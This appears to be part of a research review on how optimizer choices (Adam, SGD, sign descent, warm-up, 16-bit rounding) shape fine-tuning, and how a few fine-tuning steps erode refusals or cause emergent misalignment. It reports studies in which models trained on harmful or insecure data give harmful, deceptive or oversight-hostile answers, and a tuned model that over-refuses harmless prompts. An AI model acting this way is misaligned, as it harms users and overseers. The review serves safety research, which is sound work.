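RTE has 2,490 training examples, so three epochs in batches of 32 take 234 steps, and without the correction every step is more than twice the intended size. Warm-up doesn't solve the problem, because it ends too early. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first tenth of each run, which on RTE ends at about step 23, when uncorrected steps are still six times the intended size. MNLI, a similar task with almost 400,000 examples, takes about 37,000 steps, and uncorrected steps are within 1% of the intended size for nearly 90% of the run. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that the correction made no difference on the full MNLI dataset.

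Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. They describe bias correction as a built-in warm-up. On RTE, bias correction made fine-tuning more reliable for BERT and a related model, ALBERT, and allowed higher learning rates. RoBERTa was already more stable and gained less.

In the failed runs, the training loss stayed close to the value for a coin flip, so the models had not learned even their small training sets, which rules out overfitting. The gradients in the lower layers had almost vanished. Adam's division rescales small gradients, so those layers could still have moved, but evidently not in a useful direction.

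Mosbach and colleagues also tested whether small datasets cause failures. When they cut three datasets to 1,000 examples and trained for the usual three epochs, many more runs failed. The failures almost disappeared when they trained on the same examples for as many steps as the full dataset would take. Small datasets had caused failures by making the runs short, which left little time to recover from a bad start.

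This problem is now mostly historical because standard versions of AdamW include the correction. The experiments show that early steps several times too large can ruin a fine-tuning run. They don't test the effect of ignoring gradient size, because both versions of Adam divide by the square root of the second moment.

### Keeping only the sign

Malladi and colleagues did test it, by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base on their 14 classification tasks using sign descent without momentum. They searched the same learning rates and batch sizes as for Adam. They also fine-tuned it with SGD. The table shows results for the six tasks that compare two sentences, with 16 training examples per label. Each entry gives the mean score and its spread across five random draws of the training examples. Scores are accuracy, except on MRPC and QQP, where they are F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false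 alarms.

| Task | Sign descent | Adam | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 62.1 ± 4.1 | 56.8 ± 2.9 | 59.2 ± 2.7 |
| SNLI | 67.7 ± 2.7 | 64.6 ± 4.1 | 65.7 ± 2.7 |
| QNLI | 64.0 ± 4.8 | 63.1 ± 3.5 | 62.1 ± 3.1 |
| RTE | 60.9 ± 5.8 | 57.6 ± 6.3 | 60.0 ± 5.5 |
| MRPC | 78.4 ± 3.0 | 77.6 ± 3.1 | 73.9 ± 2.7 |
| QQP | 66.2 ± 2.1 | 61.8 ± 4.5 | 62.1 ± 2.3 |

Sign descent beat Adam on all six tasks, by an average of three points. The spreads are large enough that no single task's result is convincing, and with 64 examples per label the average lead shrank to about one point. Results on single-sentence tasks were mixed. With 16 examples per label, sign descent was 5.8 points ahead at sorting questions by type but 2.0 points behind at rating film reviews on a five-point scale. Overall, discarding the gradient's size on every step did not visibly hurt performance.

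This differs from pretraining, where Orvieto and Gower found that sign descent without momentum did barely better than clipped SGD. One likely reason is that pretraining extracts a weak signal from noisy batches over many thousands of steps, while these runs lasted about 1,000 steps and started from a model that could already do some of the tasks fairly well.

### Replacing Adam with SGD

The last column of the table shows that SGD came within four points of Adam on every task, even though SGD doesn't make equal-sized moves. This counts against any claim that fine-tuning depends on such moves.

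That result depended on the prompt. Malladi and colleagues used prompts that turn each task into filling in a blank, such as choosing "great" or "terrible" after a film review, which is close to what RoBERTa did in pretraining. When they removed the prompt and trained a new output layer instead, Adam sometimes did much better than SGD. With 16 examples per label, Adam scored 74.4% on question sorting and SGD scored 62.7%. With 64 examples per label, Adam scored 58.0% on MNLI and SGD scored 50.0%. Malladi and colleagues expect Adam to have less of an advantage when the task is simple enough for the kernel formula to describe the training.

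A chat model fine-tuned on sample replies still predicts the next token, as it did in pretraining, so in format it resembles the prompted runs. However, a model that refuses nearly every harmful request starts far from the replies it must learn, and in that respect the unprompted runs may be the better comparison.

Batch size also affects how well SGD does. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, pretrained a model with 30 million parameters at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096, tuning each optimizer separately at each size. With one sequence per batch, SGD without momentum ended with a loss similar to Adam's. The gap widened as batches grew, in line with what Kunstner and colleagues found with batches up to the whole dataset.

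They then pretrained a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and SGD with one sequence per batch matched AdamW with 512. The comparison favoured SGD somewhat, because they tried four learning rates for SGD and used published settings for AdamW. When they tuned both optimizers on a model with 124 million parameters, SGD was slightly worse.

Marek and colleagues suggest that step size explains this. For a fixed amount of data, larger batches mean fewer steps, so each step has to be longer. An optimizer computes each step from the gradient at the current point, which becomes less reliable the further the step goes. Short steps therefore don't need such a sophisticated optimizer. If the same holds in fine-tuning, SGD should do worst when all ten examples are in one batch and training takes five long steps, and better with 50 short steps on one example each.

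Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3, a four-billion-parameter model from Google, on mathematics problems and tested Adafactor, which uses a coarser form of Adam's normalization. Adafactor stores the row and column totals of the squared gradients and estimates each parameter's second moment from those. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it keeps 8,192 numbers where Adam keeps 16.8 million. In this experiment, which didn't include SGD, Adafactor with a batch size of one gave the best balance between performance and memory, so a rough estimate of each parameter's gradient size was evidently enough.

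### SGD in reinforcement learning

The most striking results for SGD come from reinforcement learning. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, trained models on problems with answers that a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem, the program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more probable. The direction of improvement is the average over attempts of

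(R − b) × ∇ log p(y | x)

Here x is the problem, y the attempt, p(y | x) the probability the model gives that attempt, and R its score. The baseline b is typically the average score of all attempts at the same problem, so an attempt affects training only if its score differs from that average. A whole attempt yields about one number of feedback, whereas supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) gets feedback on every token.

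Mukherjee and colleagues compared AdamW with three simpler optimizers. RMSprop keeps Adam's division but drops the averaging of gradients, SGD with momentum keeps the averaging but drops the division, and plain SGD drops both. The table shows mean scores over six benchmarks for two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models after about 270 steps of training on mathematics, with answers limited to about 3,000 tokens.

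| | AdamW | RMSprop | SGD with momentum | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mean score | 55.6 | 57.5 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, parameters changed | 8.7% | 13.5% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mean score | 46.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, parameters changed | 8.9% | 13.6% | 0.06% | 0.06% |

SGD matched AdamW while changing about 150 times fewer parameters in the smaller model and 870 times fewer in the larger one. In Qwen3-8B, SGD changed roughly 800,000 of the eight billion parameters. These changes were not confined to particular layers. They also had a simpler structure. In the Qwen3 models, capturing 99% of the squared change to a weight matrix took less than a third as many independent directions with SGD as with AdamW.

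The scores are noisy. Two of the benchmarks are mathematics competitions with 30 questions each, so one question moves the overall mean by 0.6 points, more than SGD's lead over AdamW on Qwen3-8B. SGD with momentum scored low on that model almost entirely because of those two competitions. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, SGD with momentum came within three points of plain SGD. SGD and AdamW also scored about the same on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at 29.4 and 29.2.

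Qwen3-1.7B solved an average of 50.5% of programming problems on the first attempt after training with SGD, and 41.8% after AdamW. With ten attempts, the figures were 61.2% and 59.6%, so SGD mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could solve after training with either optimizer. In a longer run of 500 steps on tasks that got harder as the model improved, SGD scored 0.6 or 1.5 points lower than AdamW, depending on the length limit.

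SGD needed a far higher learning rate than AdamW, 0.1 compared with 10⁻⁶. When Mukherjee and colleagues tried five rates on Qwen3-8B, SGD reached a similar reward at 0.1 and at 1, did worse at 0.01, and collapsed at 10. The worse result at 0.01 shows that the good scores came from training with SGD and not from leaving the model alone.

### How 16-bit rounding hides small updates

In these percentages, a parameter counts as changed only if its final value differs from its starting value by more than 10⁻⁵, and the model was stored in a 16-bit format called bfloat16.

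The format keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, a typical size for a weight, the available values are about 0.00012 apart. If an update moves a weight by less than half that gap, 0.00006, rounding cancels the change. A program that stored weights only in this format and rounded after every step would therefore lose every Adam step of 5 × 10⁻⁵ on a weight of 0.02. A weight of 0.01 would move, because the gaps are half as wide there. If the weights follow a normal distribution with a typical size of 0.02, about 57% of them are small enough for such a step to change them.

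Mukherjee and colleagues used the standard remedy of keeping a second copy of the weights in 32-bit precision. The optimizer updates this copy, so small changes add up until they are large enough to change the 16-bit weights. In a five-step run with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a steady gradient moves a weight in the 32-bit copy by 0.00025. For a weight of 0.02, that is about twice the gap between neighboring 16-bit values, so the change survives rounding. Marek and colleagues avoided the second copy by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average result equals the unrounded value. A step of 5 × 10⁻⁵ then moves a weight of 0.02 by a full gap 41% of the time and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

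A rough calculation shows why SGD changed so few weights. In one of the programming runs, the square root of Adam's second moment was between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ for most parameters. With gradients of that size and a learning rate of 0.1, SGD moves a parameter by between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ per step. Even if the gradient never changed direction, 270 steps would move it by at most 0.000027, less than half of what a weight of 0.02 needs to reach the next representable value. Only parameters with unusually large gradients move far enough to change.

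AdamW can move each parameter by up to 10⁻⁶ per step, however small its gradient. Over 270 steps, a steady gradient could therefore move a weight by 0.00027, more than four times the amount needed for a change to register. If the gradient is pure noise, the weight typically ends only about 16 learning rates, or 0.000016, from where it started. This may be why more than 90% of the parameters stayed the same even with AdamW.

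Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture a similar explanation, that AdamW's division by gradient size amplifies small updates that rounding would otherwise erase. The comparison of four optimizers supports this. RMSprop and AdamW, which both divide by gradient size, changed around a tenth of the parameters, while both kinds of SGD, which don't, changed almost none. Averaging the gradients made no such difference. A more direct test would repeat the comparison with 32-bit weights throughout and look at the whole distribution of changes.

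The exact percentages depend on choices that have little to do with learning. SGD worked about as well at a learning rate of 1, where its steps would be roughly ten times larger and more weights would pass the threshold. The threshold also misses changes to very small weights, because the 16-bit format can represent changes of less than 10⁻⁵ in weights below about 0.002. The figures don't carry over to a five-step run either. At AdamW's learning rate of 10⁻⁶, five steps move a parameter by about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so by this measure nothing would have changed. Qi and colleagues' rate is 50 times higher, so if the weights are stored precisely enough, a single step moves a parameter past the threshold whenever its gradient is well above epsilon.

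### Why supervised fine-tuning may differ

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that Adam matters less in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. They base this on two measurements of Qwen3-1.7B at step 50, one during reinforcement learning on programming problems and one during supervised fine-tuning on sample code.

The cosine similarity between the current gradient and the running average of earlier ones was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. A similarity of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The supervised run used batches of 256 from OpenCodeInstruct, a set of programming exercises with model solutions, filtered for solutions that passed at least 90% of their tests. If the noise is independent from batch to batch, a similarity of 0.997 means the noise in one batch's gradient is only about 8% as long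 as the steady part.

A gradient this steady is close to the ten-example case, in which few of Adam's moves cancel. In reinforcement learning, many cancel because the gradient changes direction from step to step. The reinforcement learning results may therefore not apply to supervised fine-tuning, although one measurement of one model is limited evidence. Cosine similarity also depends mostly on the parameters with large gradients, so it could be near 1 even if most of the small gradients, which Adam amplifies, were noisy.

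The other measurement is less convincing. The standard deviation of the root of the second moment across parameters was 22 times as large in supervised fine-tuning as in reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues take this as a sign that Adam's separate step sizes matter less in reinforcement learning. But if every gradient were 22 times larger, the standard deviation would also be 22 times larger and Adam's steps would be the same. The importance of separate step sizes depends on how much the gradients differ relative to one another. In their own reinforcement learning run, the learning rate divided by the root of the second moment ranged from about 0.1 to 100, a thousandfold difference between parameters.

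So similar gradient sizes across parameters cannot explain SGD's success in reinforcement learning. It seems more likely that updating the parameters with large gradients was enough to improve the scores, and that AdamW's extra changes to the other parameters helped little.

### Forgetting

Experiments on forgetting don't support the simple idea that Adam damages a model's other abilities more than SGD does by moving many parameters that the task doesn't need.

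In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) pretrained the small version of GPT-2 once with AdamW and once with Muon. Muon works on each weight matrix as a whole, rescaling the running average of its gradients so that the update is equally strong in every direction, including those where the gradient was weak. They then fine-tuned both models on mathematics, instruction-following and programming data. They measured learning by the loss on the new data and forgetting by the loss on held-out web text.

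A low learning rate reduces both learning and forgetting, so comparing single runs can be misleading. Liu and colleagues tried a range of learning rates for each optimizer, evaluated the models at several points in training, and compared the least forgetting each optimizer achieved for a given amount of learning. On all three kinds of data, fine-tuning with the same optimizer as in pretraining, whether AdamW or Muon, gave the best results. Models fine-tuned with SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot significantly more for the same amount of learning.

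AdamW also gave the best trade-off on Llama-2-7B, which Meta pretrained with AdamW and used as the base model for Llama-2-7b-Chat. After one epoch of mathematics training, AdamW beat both Muon and LoRA. In the GPT-2 experiments, Liu and colleagues found that LoRA tended to forget less when they chose its learning rate for the best learning, as many people expect because LoRA restricts how the weights can change. But for every LoRA model, some fully fine-tuned model had learned at least as much and forgotten less.

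Their explanation starts from the fact that pretraining has already brought the loss on ordinary text close to a minimum, where its gradient is near zero. A small change Δ to the weights then raises that loss by approximately

½ Δᵀ H Δ

where H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A long change along flat directions may cost almost nothing, and a short one along a steep direction can cost a lot. How much the model forgets therefore depends on which directions the optimizer favours, as well as on how far the weights move.

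Liu and colleagues argue that pretraining adapts the model to its optimizer. If an optimizer moves no weight in a layer by more than α, the layer's outputs for an input x change by at most

α × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

If an input has 4,096 entries that are all 1, moving each weight by 5 × 10⁻⁵ can change an output by up to 0.20. If instead 41 entries are 10 and the rest are zero, the input vector has almost the same length, but the output can change by at most 0.02. Liu and colleagues found that layer inputs are more concentrated in a few entries in models pretrained with AdamW than in models pretrained with Muon. A model pretrained with AdamW may therefore tolerate equal-sized weight changes unusually well. The researchers' theory relies on simplifying assumptions, but the measurements fit it.

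Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) cite the mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers as a reason to fine-tune Muon-pretrained models with Muon in *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*. They also note that Muon often does about as well as AdamW on models pretrained with AdamW, so a mismatch doesn't always hurt performance.

In a much larger comparison, Li and colleagues pretrained models with 30 million to 600 million parameters using AdamW or Muon, then carried out about 29,000 fine-tuning runs on four datasets. Fine-tuning with AdamW was consistently better than with Muon on models pretrained with AdamW, but neither optimizer was consistently better on models pretrained with Muon. Matching the fine-tuning optimizer to the pretraining optimizer therefore seems to be safe advice for models pretrained with AdamW, but not a general rule.

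The better optimizer also depended on the amount of pretraining data. Muon-pretrained models had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting when data was limited, but AdamW-pretrained models overtook them with enough data, even though Muon always reached a lower pretraining loss. On one mathematics dataset, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens of pretraining data per parameter for the smallest models, and at only 10 for the largest. Li and colleagues trace the reversal to how far the correct token's logit stands above the others, relative to how widely the others are spread. With enough data, the AdamW-pretrained models had the larger ratio, so fine-tuning could disturb their logits more before their answers changed.

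### Spreading change and using it

Adam's normalization changes far more weights than SGD does, at least in reinforcement learning, and comparing AdamW with RMSprop and the two kinds of SGD links this to the division by gradient size. But models can improve substantially without that division. SGD produced equally good mathematics scores while measurably changing about one weight in 10,000, and it fine-tuned RoBERTa about as well as Adam when the task had a suitable prompt. So a large change in behaviour is not in itself evidence that Adam's tiny, widespread updates caused it.

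The spread is not obviously harmful either, since SGD caused more forgetting than AdamW did in Liu and colleagues' runs. However, they measured forgetting by average loss on web text, which contains few requests for help with anything dangerous. A chat model could stop refusing such requests and still predict that text almost as well as before.

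## Studies of behaviour after a few steps of fine-tuning

To test whether fine-tuned models still refuse harmful requests, Qi and colleagues (2023) wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories, and used GPT-4 to score each answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

The five-step run on ten examples trained every parameter of Llama-2-7b-Chat with AdamW at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the harmfulness rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0%. It reached 80.3% with 50 examples and 80.0% with 100. Those runs also used batches of ten, so they took 25 and 50 steps, and we can't separate the effect of more examples from that of more steps. With a different set of ten examples, the rate rose from 0% to 54.2% after three steps and 72.1% after five, and was 68.2% after ten.

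A few AdamW steps are therefore enough to change this behaviour a great deal, but the change doesn't seem to require small updates to billions of parameters. Qi and colleagues also trained the model for one epoch on Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 harmless instructions and answers. Full fine-tuning raised the harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 16.1%. Prefix tuning, which trains only some extra vectors that the model processes along with the prompt, raised it to 24.8% without changing any of the model's original weights. The comparison isn't even, because the prefix run had a learning rate 500 times higher and took eight times as many steps.

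For full fine-tuning on Alpaca, they also varied the learning rate and batch size. These are the harmfulness rates after one epoch:

| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

Raising the learning rate by a factor of 2.5 roughly doubled the harmfulness rate at every batch size. This fits the idea that step size matters, but the total distance a parameter can travel doesn't explain the pattern. At the lower learning rate with batches of 16, an epoch takes about 3,100 steps, and a steady gradient could move a parameter by 0.06. At the higher rate with batches of 128, an epoch takes about 390 steps and the parameter could move by only 0.02, yet this run did more harm. Training for longer at the lower rate also didn't add much harm. With batches of 128,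 the harmfulness rate was 16.7% after three epochs and 13.0% after five. One possible explanation is that most of the damage happens early, when the size of each step matters most.

### The first ten steps

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 harmful examples, using AdamW with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 64. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% before training to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Six steps at this learning rate move a parameter with a steady gradient by 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, about half as far as the five steps in the 2023 run.

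When the fine-tuning data was harmless, most of the rise in harmful answers also came early. After ten steps on Samsum, a set of dialogues with summaries, 22.1% of answers were harmful, compared with 25.5% after the full run of more than 600 steps. On SQL Create Context, which pairs questions with database queries, the rate was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end.

The most informative test added a warm-up over the first ten steps, with the model, data, optimizer and peak learning rate unchanged. It gave these shares of harmful answers at the end of training:

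| Training data | No warm-up | Ten-step warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.8% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% |

On the three harmless datasets, scores on the trained task changed by no more than 0.2 points. The warm-up removes about five full steps' worth of movement, less than 1% of the total in a run of over 600 steps, yet on Samsum it prevented more than four fifths of the harm. This is good evidence that the size of the first few steps matters.

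Qi and colleagues (2024) argue that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. A chat model assigns high probability to opening its reply to an ordinary request with something like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in these datasets often begin without any such phrase. The first batches therefore produce large gradients at the opening tokens, which may disrupt refusals. With a warm-up, the model may learn the new openings while the steps are still small, so that these gradients have shrunk by the time the steps reach full size. Harmful examples, by contrast, train the model to comply throughout the run, so a warm-up only delays the loss of refusals.

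But the same thing could happen with SGD. A large initial gradient would make its first steps the largest of the run, and a warm-up would shrink them. The experiment shows that full-sized early steps can be harmful, but not that Adam's equal-sized moves cause the harm.

Another experiment in the paper shows how much the direction of the steps matters. The researchers changed the loss so that each token's gradient gets a weight of

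2 / (1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p is the model's current probability for the token and p₀ is its probability before fine-tuning. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If the third token of an answer becomes ten times as probable as it was, its weight falls to 2%, while a later token would keep 89%. On the harmful examples, with the same optimizer, learning rate and warm-up, this cut the share of harmful answers from 89.4% to 4.6%. Adam largely cancels a uniform reduction in the gradient, so the protection probably came from changing the balance between tokens.

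### Tuning the settings

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) tested how much better training settings could reduce the damage to a model's safety from fine-tuning on harmless data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on Dolly, about 15,000 harmless instructions and answers, using AdamW throughout. They then gave the model 520 harmful requests and counted an answer as unsafe if it contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. With a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and small batches, 15.96% of answers were unsafe.

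They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches whose gradients they combined before each step. When a setting slowed learning, they trained for more epochs, so the comparison keeps general performance roughly similar, but not the number of steps. The best settings gave 4.62% unsafe answers, with a slightly higher score on an instruction-following test. Tuning these settings also cut unsafe answers in two other models, from 63.5% to 13.3% in a three-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 49.0% to 18.3% in a Phi model.

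Some of this improvement may come from the models becoming more likely to refuse anything suspicious. On harmless prompts designed to resemble harmful ones, the tuned Llama model scored 74.8%, down from 80.5% before tuning, and the other two models also got worse.

The benefit of a lower learning rate fits the step-size explanation, but it doesn't distinguish Adam from SGD, because a lower learning rate shortens the steps of both. Larger batches reduce both gradient noise and the number of steps per epoch, so their benefit could have more than one cause.

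Kim and colleagues got even fewer unsafe answers, 2.70%, by averaging the model's weights over time:

θ_EMA,ₜ = η θ_EMA,ₜ₋₁ + (1 − η) θₜ

Here θₜ is the set of weights after step t, and η controls how much of the old average remains. The proposed explanation is that the average keeps the model close to its original weights, preserving what it learned about safety. The formula doesn't support this, because at the value of η that worked best, 0.25, the original weights make up only 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, of the average after five steps. If averaging does keep the model near its starting point, the method must involve something the formula leaves out.

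They also found that models whose weights had moved further from the original tended to give more unsafe answers. But distance is a poor guide when the directions differ, because training can undo refusals with much less movement than random noise. When they added random noise to the weights, refusals disappeared at a standard deviation of 0.004 per parameter, while general performance declined more slowly. That is 16 times as far as any parameter is likely to have moved in the five-step run of Qi and colleagues (2023), after which the model gave harmful answers to half the test instructions.

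The choice of data had a larger effect than any of the settings. Fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another harmless instruction dataset, led to no unsafe answers, and with 50,000 examples 0.19% of answers were unsafe. The smaller ORCA sample was about the size of Dolly, so with the same settings the two runs would take a similar number of steps of similar size. Full-sized AdamW steps are therefore not enough to make a model unsafe.

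It may be hard to find safe examples by looking at their gradients. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned models on just 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, after making sure the models refused every harmful request in the test. For one model, attacks succeeded 83.0% of the time after training on the examples whose gradients conflicted most with safety training, and 54.2% after training on those that conflicted least. Even the least conflicting examples left every model with an attack success rate above 52%. Conflict between raw gradients is also an imperfect measure of conflict between Adam's updates, because Adam divides each parameter's gradient by its typical size, which changes the direction of the update.

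### Learning the task before becoming misaligned

Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, gives harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied when this happens during training. They fine-tuned 12 open models with LoRA on 5,400 examples of insecure code, for about 40 steps each, and repeated most of the runs with a second random seed.

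At regular checkpoints, the models completed 240 open-ended sentences three times each, and another AI model scored the completions for alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein compared each model with a control trained on secure code. They called a checkpoint safe if the difference was not statistically significant, and looked for the latest safe checkpoint in each run.

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds, while three other models did with one seed. In both DeepSeek-V3.1 runs, the latest safe checkpoint was at step 8, when the model had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill in one run and all of it in the other. Across all seven runs that ended in misalignment, the latest safe checkpoint came between steps 8 and 36, when the models had learned 93% of the skill on average.

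If large early steps were enough to cause broad misbehaviour, it should have appeared before step 8. Its later appearance fits better with what the algebra predicts for Adam. Once a model has nearly learned a task, its gradients shrink and SGD nearly stops, but Adam's steps shrink much less. Further training with Adam therefore keeps changing the model without teaching it much more about the task. However, Schreiber and Goldstein do not name their optimizer and did not test whether misalignment would appear later, or not at all, with SGD.

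A model described as "safe" here may still differ slightly from its control, because a small difference can fall short of statistical significance. To look for hidden changes, Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped models system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour. On three such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, much closer to the fully trained model (52–53%) than to the control (21–27%). The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 was closer to its control. So in at least one model, the change seems to have begun before it was visible on ordinary prompts.

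The timing also depended on the data. The same 12 models all became misaligned when trained on reckless medical advice. The latest safe checkpoint was at step 4 or earlier, and one model had no safe checkpoint. For DeepSeek-V3.1 it was at step 3, compared with step 8 when the model was trained on code. The learning rate was set for each model by a rule of thumb, so this difference probably reflects the data more than the size of the steps. The medical examples are also closer in subject to the test's questions about harm and safety.

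OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide intermediate checkpoints, so the researchers instead lowered the learning rate for GPT-4o to 3% of the default. This reduced the alignment gap between the insecure-code model and its control by 76.5%, from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale, while the model kept 97.7% of the task skill. The default steps were evidently much larger than the task required. But the researchers tested only one lower rate, and customers cannot see or choose the service's optimizer settings, so again the result shows that behaviour is sensitive to step size but does not tie that sensitivity to Adam.

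### What a gradient norm measures

Training programs usually record the gradient norm at each step, but with Adam this can be a very misleading measure of the size of the update. With SGD at a fixed learning rate, the update is proportional to the gradient, so halving the norm halves the step.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with LoRA on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, for about 700 steps per phase. Gradient norms were lower during the safe phase, and they concluded that safe examples "require weaker updates". They suggested that the model may resist misalignment, so that risky examples need larger updates.

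The paper does not name its optimizer. If it was Adam or AdamW, as is usual for fine-tuning, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose every parameter has a steady gradient, and all the gradients are half as large on safe data as on risky data. If the optimizer's state is reset before each phase, Adam's steps are the same size in both phases, apart from the effect of epsilon.

If the optimizer carries its averages over from one phase to the next, the gradient norm has some effect, because the second moment still contains the larger gradients from the risky phase. With the default decay rates and the norm at half its earlier value throughout, each step would be about 0.52 times the learning rate 50 steps after the switch, and about 0.71 times by the end of the 700-step phase. The step size depends on how the current gradient compares with recent ones, not on the norm alone.

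A low gradient norm can simply mean that the model already predicts the examples well, or that the gradients from different tokens partly cancel. Longer answers may also lower the norm if the loss is averaged over tokens, because they have more tokens whose gradients can cancel. The safe answers in Rao and colleagues' original dataset were much longer than the risky ones, and this difference had already distorted one of their results. After the safe phase, the model seemed to resist further misalignment, but once they matched the lengths, risky data could misalign it again.

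Qi and colleagues (2024) suggest that large gradient norms on the opening tokens produce excessively large steps, which damage refusals. But they used AdamW, so a large norm would not have made the first step larger. It would have given the opening tokens more influence over the signs of the gradients, and so over the direction of the step. Their warm-up result doesn't depend on their gradient-norm explanation, because a warm-up reduces Adam's steps directly.

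Kim and colleagues found that gradient clipping reduced unsafe answers from 15.96% to 9.62%, which they attribute to more stable training. But with AdamW, shrinking every gradient by the same factor would have almost no effect on the steps, so any benefit more likely came from clipping some batches more than others, which limits how much an unusual batch contributes to Adam's averages.

Researchers can measure how far a step moves a model by saving the weights before and after it and computing the length of the difference. Doing this separately for each layer would also show which layers move most. With LoRA, the useful quantity is the change in the product BA.

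## Matched controls and other explanations of the same shifts

If full-sized AdamW steps were enough to make a model misbehave, training on good answers should do about as much harm as training on bad ones with the same optimizer settings. Researchers who study emergent misalignment often run both kinds of training to check that the bad answers cause the harm.

### Good and bad answers with the same settings

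In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets of bad answers, such as incorrect legal advice and insecure code. They then repeated every run with good answers. For 12 of the datasets, the good and bad versions differ only in the answers. Every run made one pass through the data, using rank-32 LoRA and AdamW with a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

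The test had about 3,200 prompts covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, and left out prompts on the same subject as the training data. For each kind, they computed a shift:

Δ = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived users 40% of the time before training and 70% after, the shift is 0.5. These are the averages over all the models and datasets:

| Behaviour | Trained on bad answers | Trained on good answers |
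|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Hostility to human oversight | 0.232 | 0.002 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with users' false beliefs) | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 0.042 | −0.021 |
| Overall | 0.233 | −0.023 |

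Training on good answers left the models slightly better behaved on average, so AdamW's step size can't be enough to cause emergent misalignment. The one clear exception was Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code, which had an overall shift of 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. The secure-code dataset is the only control whose prompts differ from those of its bad counterpart, so the prompts could account for some of the difference between the two.

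The runs aren't perfectly matched. Each step used about 16,384 tokens, so if the good examples were 20% longer, that run would take about 20% more steps. More importantly, identical AdamW settings limit how far a parameter can move but don't determine how far it does. If the models would have given most of the good answers anyway, the gradients from those answers may have been noisier, so more of Adam's moves would have cancelled and the control models may have moved less. Even then, step size alone wouldn't explain the shifts, because the distance moved would depend on the data as well as the optimizer.

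Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment, used a tighter control for insecure code. They kept the code and changed only the users' requests, which now asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Models trained on this educational version did not become broadly misaligned, according to the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with their paper. By contrast, follow-up work they cite in their replies to the referees found that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 48% of the time after training on insecure code.

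Betley and colleagues take this to mean that the model learns something about the intent behind the code. One referee objected that the educational prompts may provide a strong, benign context that overrides any broader effect. Under either explanation, the same code had very different effects depending on the request before it.

The proportion of bad examples matters too. In experiments by Miles Wang and others at OpenAI, which the *Peer Review File* also summarizes, insecure code caused misalignment only when about 75% of the examples were bad, while 25% was enough for bad medical advice.

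The model can matter as much as the data. With the same datasets and AdamW settings, Domingues and colleagues found an average shift of 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. They suggest that Qwen3.8's unusual architecture limited what LoRA could change, since the adapters reached the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. But the adapters also reached the feed-forward weights in all 64 layers, so AdamW was updating every layer, and the model's behaviour still barely changed.

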